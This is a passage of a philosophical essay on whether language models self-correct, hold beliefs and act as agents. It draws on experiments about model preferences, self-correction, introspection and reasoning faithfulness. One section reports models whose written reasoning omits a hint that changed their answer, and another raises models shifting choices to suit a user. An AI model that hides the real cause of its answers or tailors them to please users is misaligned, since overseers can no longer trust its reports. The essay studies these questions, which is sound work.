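The rats that came to dislike a food worked less hard for it. Zhou and Ackerman looked for a similar effect in language models. They asked models to write competition entries (essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations) and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other models, which were not told what the sponsor had promised, then judged the entries.

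Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after a plea to do well won 76.8 per cent of the time against entries written without it. So the models could do better work, but the outcomes they had chosen gave them no detectable incentive to do it.

The models may not have taken the sponsor seriously, but when winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries written with no sponsor, which suggests that they did. A better explanation is that they may have worked like a conscientious translator, who does equally good work whatever her client does with the money. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models have no preferences, but a ranking that affects only answers to questions about the ranking explains much less behaviour than the rat's dislike of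 its food does.

### Checking with and without help

A model writing a program can run it, read the error message and change the faulty line, but this is only error correction. A model that finds a mistake without running anything is a better candidate for self-correction.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their answers without outside feedback, which they called "intrinsic self-correction". The models struggled to improve and sometimes did worse. GPT-4's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent after one review. Some earlier successes had depended on the experimenter telling the model when its answer was already right. A request to review an answer may also suggest that something is wrong with it, which may lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

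Later experimenters have tried to avoid this problem. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), for example, one prompt gives the model its earlier answer and a critique of it, with instructions to fix any errors identified in the critique and otherwise keep the original reasoning. This separates finding errors from fixing them, and finding them seems to be much of the difficulty. *AhaPro* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which models were better at correcting an error when told where it was.

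Models may find errors harder to see in their own writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) planted the same mistakes either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The 14 non-reasoning models tested could correct mistakes in the user's message but on average failed to correct 64.5 per cent of the same mistakes in their own answers. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced these failures by 89.3 per cent. The models evidently had the ability to correct the mistakes but didn't use it, like the woman who went weeks without comparing her beliefs about the passport, although she eventually compared them without being prompted.

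Reasoning models often write "wait" without being prompted, but this doesn't always help. Liv d'Aliberti and Manoel Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million pieces of written reasoning for places where a model changed its approach. These changes were rare, became no more common with training and seldom improved accuracy. Prompting a model to reconsider when it was very unsure did help. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that, past a certain point, longer self-correction goes with lower accuracy in small models, including small reasoning models. This could be partly because harder problems take longer.

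Much of this evidence comes from small or openly available models, and the largest commercial ones may check themselves more reliably. But it still shows that a model can write as if it were correcting itself without improving its answers.

### Conflicts among its own answers

A model's answers can also conflict with each other even when none of them is wrong by an outside standard. This is closer to the passport case. The models Ajayi and colleagues tested gave conflicting answers of this kind, but each choice was a separate request. A model that had just chosen the weaker of two statements over an alternative had no record of that choice when it considered the stronger one, so it had no chance to notice a conflict.

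A fairer test would repeat Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment on a model by showing it pairs of its own conflicting choices side by side. The comparison with opposite rules would matter even more here, because developers train models partly on what users approve of, and a model might change its choices to fit any rule that a user appears to support.

A model's correction may not last, even if it looks sincere. When the woman admits that her passport can't be in both places, her sister can expect her to remember it tomorrow. But a model may admit a mistake to one user on Monday and repeat it to another on Tuesday, because the conversation hasn't changed the numbers inside the model. Users can hold a model to its admission, as Pettit's account requires, within a conversation, and perhaps for longer if the system saves notes. Its developers would usually have to retrain it to make the correction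 apply across conversations.

### Does the written reasoning do the correcting?

A model's written reasoning might produce its answer, or it might be a plausible story that accompanies an answer the model would have given anyway. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it, then checking whether the final answer changed. It often did on some tasks and rarely on others, so how much the answer depends on the written reasoning varies by task.

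*AhaPro* applies this method to changes of mind. It starts from a point where the model's reasoning has run into a conflict, then varies whether the model keeps its earlier reasoning and whether it gets an independent search for possible answers. If the model solves the puzzle equally well after the experimenter deletes its earlier reasoning, it has probably just made a fresh attempt. If it does better with the earlier reasoning in view, it may be using what went wrong. Only the second case would be much like what the woman did when she compared her memories.

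A model's written reasoning can also leave out the real cause of its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the answer in the hint, the team checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent.

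These figures resemble the results of the experiment with swapped photographs, in which people confidently explained choices they hadn't made. The written steps may still be useful. A model may need to write out a long multiplication to get it right, even if it doesn't mention that a hint influenced it. But if the steps omit the reason a model changed its answer, we can't tell from them whether it did so because it found a fault.

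*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), another Anthropic study, tested whether models can report what is happening inside them. Jack Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity a particular idea produces in a model. He then added this pattern while the model was doing something else and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the idea about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials where he added nothing, it never claimed to detect an idea.

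Lindsey also put an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said that the word was an accident. But when he first added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, it was more likely to say that it had meant the word and to invent an explanation. It seems to have checked the word against a trace of what it had been about to say. This is some of the best evidence that a model can detect a fault in its own output by comparing internal states, though it also shows that the ability is unreliable and easy to fool.

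### Does training make an agent?

Even if a model can't correct itself reliably, it might be a simpler kind of agent. The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks this depends on how it learned. A spam filter typically learns from emails that people have already labelled, which is called supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives rewards for some of the results. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin accepts that both kinds of system learn to give different outputs for different inputs, which is enough for agency on Fred Dretske's account. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the effects of outputs. It produces systems that use their outputs' effects on later inputs to do well over a series of steps, which Butlin thinks makes them agents in a minimal sense.

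Learning to predict the next word of existing text is much like the spam filter's training, so it wouldn't make a model an agent on this view. But training on checked answers is reinforcement learning. Each word the model writes becomes part of the text it reads next, so writing "let me check" changes its later input, and training rewards this if the right answer follows. This seems to satisfy Butlin's condition, even if the model affects nothing except the text it writes.

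Imitation is the hardest case for Butlin. Developers often use supervised learning to train a small model on the written reasoning of a large one, and the small model may then check its answers in much the same way. On Butlin's view, the large model would be an agent and the small one might not be, even if the two worked alike inside. He could reply that only the large model's training selected outputs for what they achieve, so only the large model has goals. But it is odd for two systems that now do the same things through the same internal processes to differ in agency because of their history.

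Leonard Dung avoids this sharp division by treating agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions: how goal-directed a system is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and how far it acts for reasons. The table-top robot affects the world directly but doesn't plan. A language model that only answers questions may plan a holiday but can't book it. Connecting it to a web browser and a bank card would raise its score for affecting the world without changing the model itself.

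This is a useful way to compare systems, but it doesn't settle whether self-correction is necessary. Two philosophers could agree on a model's score for planning and disagree about whether it acts for reasons at all, because one of them thinks acting for reasons requires criticising them. Dung can say that whether a system is an agent has no sharper answer than whether a person is tall. That may be true, but someone who thinks self-correction is necessary would reply that a system without it scores zero for acting for reasons.

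### Does it believe what it writes?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have beliefs, desires and intentions. They first ask whether a model has internal states that represent the world, and then whether those states give it stable dispositions to act. On the first question, they argue that models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation, drawing on research that looks for such states inside the models. In a preprint of the paper, they judged the evidence on the second question inconclusive.

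That caution fits the newer experiments. A model whose choices follow a ranking has some stable dispositions, but they are less impressive if the ranking changes with the format and doesn't affect how well the model works. The most serious objection to attributing beliefs to a model is that asking it for the capital of France amounts to asking how a text containing that question is likely to continue. The model would then have information about texts but no opinion about France. Goldstein and Levinstein can reply that predicting texts well may require representing what the texts are about. The objection still has some force, because the same model will argue that the earth is flat if the prompt asks it to play someone who believes that. At most, some of what it writes expresses its beliefs, and we need a way to tell which parts do.

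Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider whether a model might have no attitudes and merely pass on what people have written, as a library does. They think this view explains a good deal but has difficulty when a model introduces a new name. Suppose a model finds an unfamiliar fault in a program, calls it "the Tuesday bug" and keeps using the name correctly. No earlier writer can have given the name its meaning. One explanation is that the model intended to refer to the fault, but this relies on a view like Dennett's, which Block's lookup table challenges.

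### Holding oneself to a standard

The American philosopher John Haugeland would have thought that even a model with stable beliefs lacked something essential. He had complained since the 1970s that computers "don't give a damn". In *Authentic Intentionality* (2002), he explained what caring about the truth involves, using science as his main example. If a chemist measures a boiling point twice and gets results that can't both be right, she first checks whether she did the measurements properly. If she did, she asks whether the method is any good. If it keeps producing impossible results after every repair, she has to be willing to give up the theory that says they are impossible. In an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland describes this willingness as a form of responsibility.

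For Haugeland, then, self-correction requires the chemist to hold herself to a standard and also be able to question it. A reasoning model does something like holding itself to a standard when it reworks an answer that fails its own check. The ability to question the standard is harder to find, and training on checked answers may even discourage it. If the answer key for a maths problem is wrong, training rewards the model for matching the key, but not for giving the right answer and explaining why the key is wrong.

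A model can write a good criticism of an answer key when asked. Haugeland would ask whether anything is at stake for the model in doing so. The chemist can't accept her impossible result and carry on as before, because she is committed to getting the boiling point right. If a model finds the same conflict and the user says it doesn't matter, the model may move on to the next request.

Haugeland's requirement excludes too much if it is a test for having any thoughts at all. Dogs and three-year-olds can't question the standards by which they judge what is true, and plenty of adults never question theirs. In the interview, Haugeland presents responsibility as the defining feature of human intelligence, which supports only the modest claim. It gives us a reason to distinguish the chemist from the language model, but also from the rat, which wants its food and acts on what it knows without being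 responsible for any of it.
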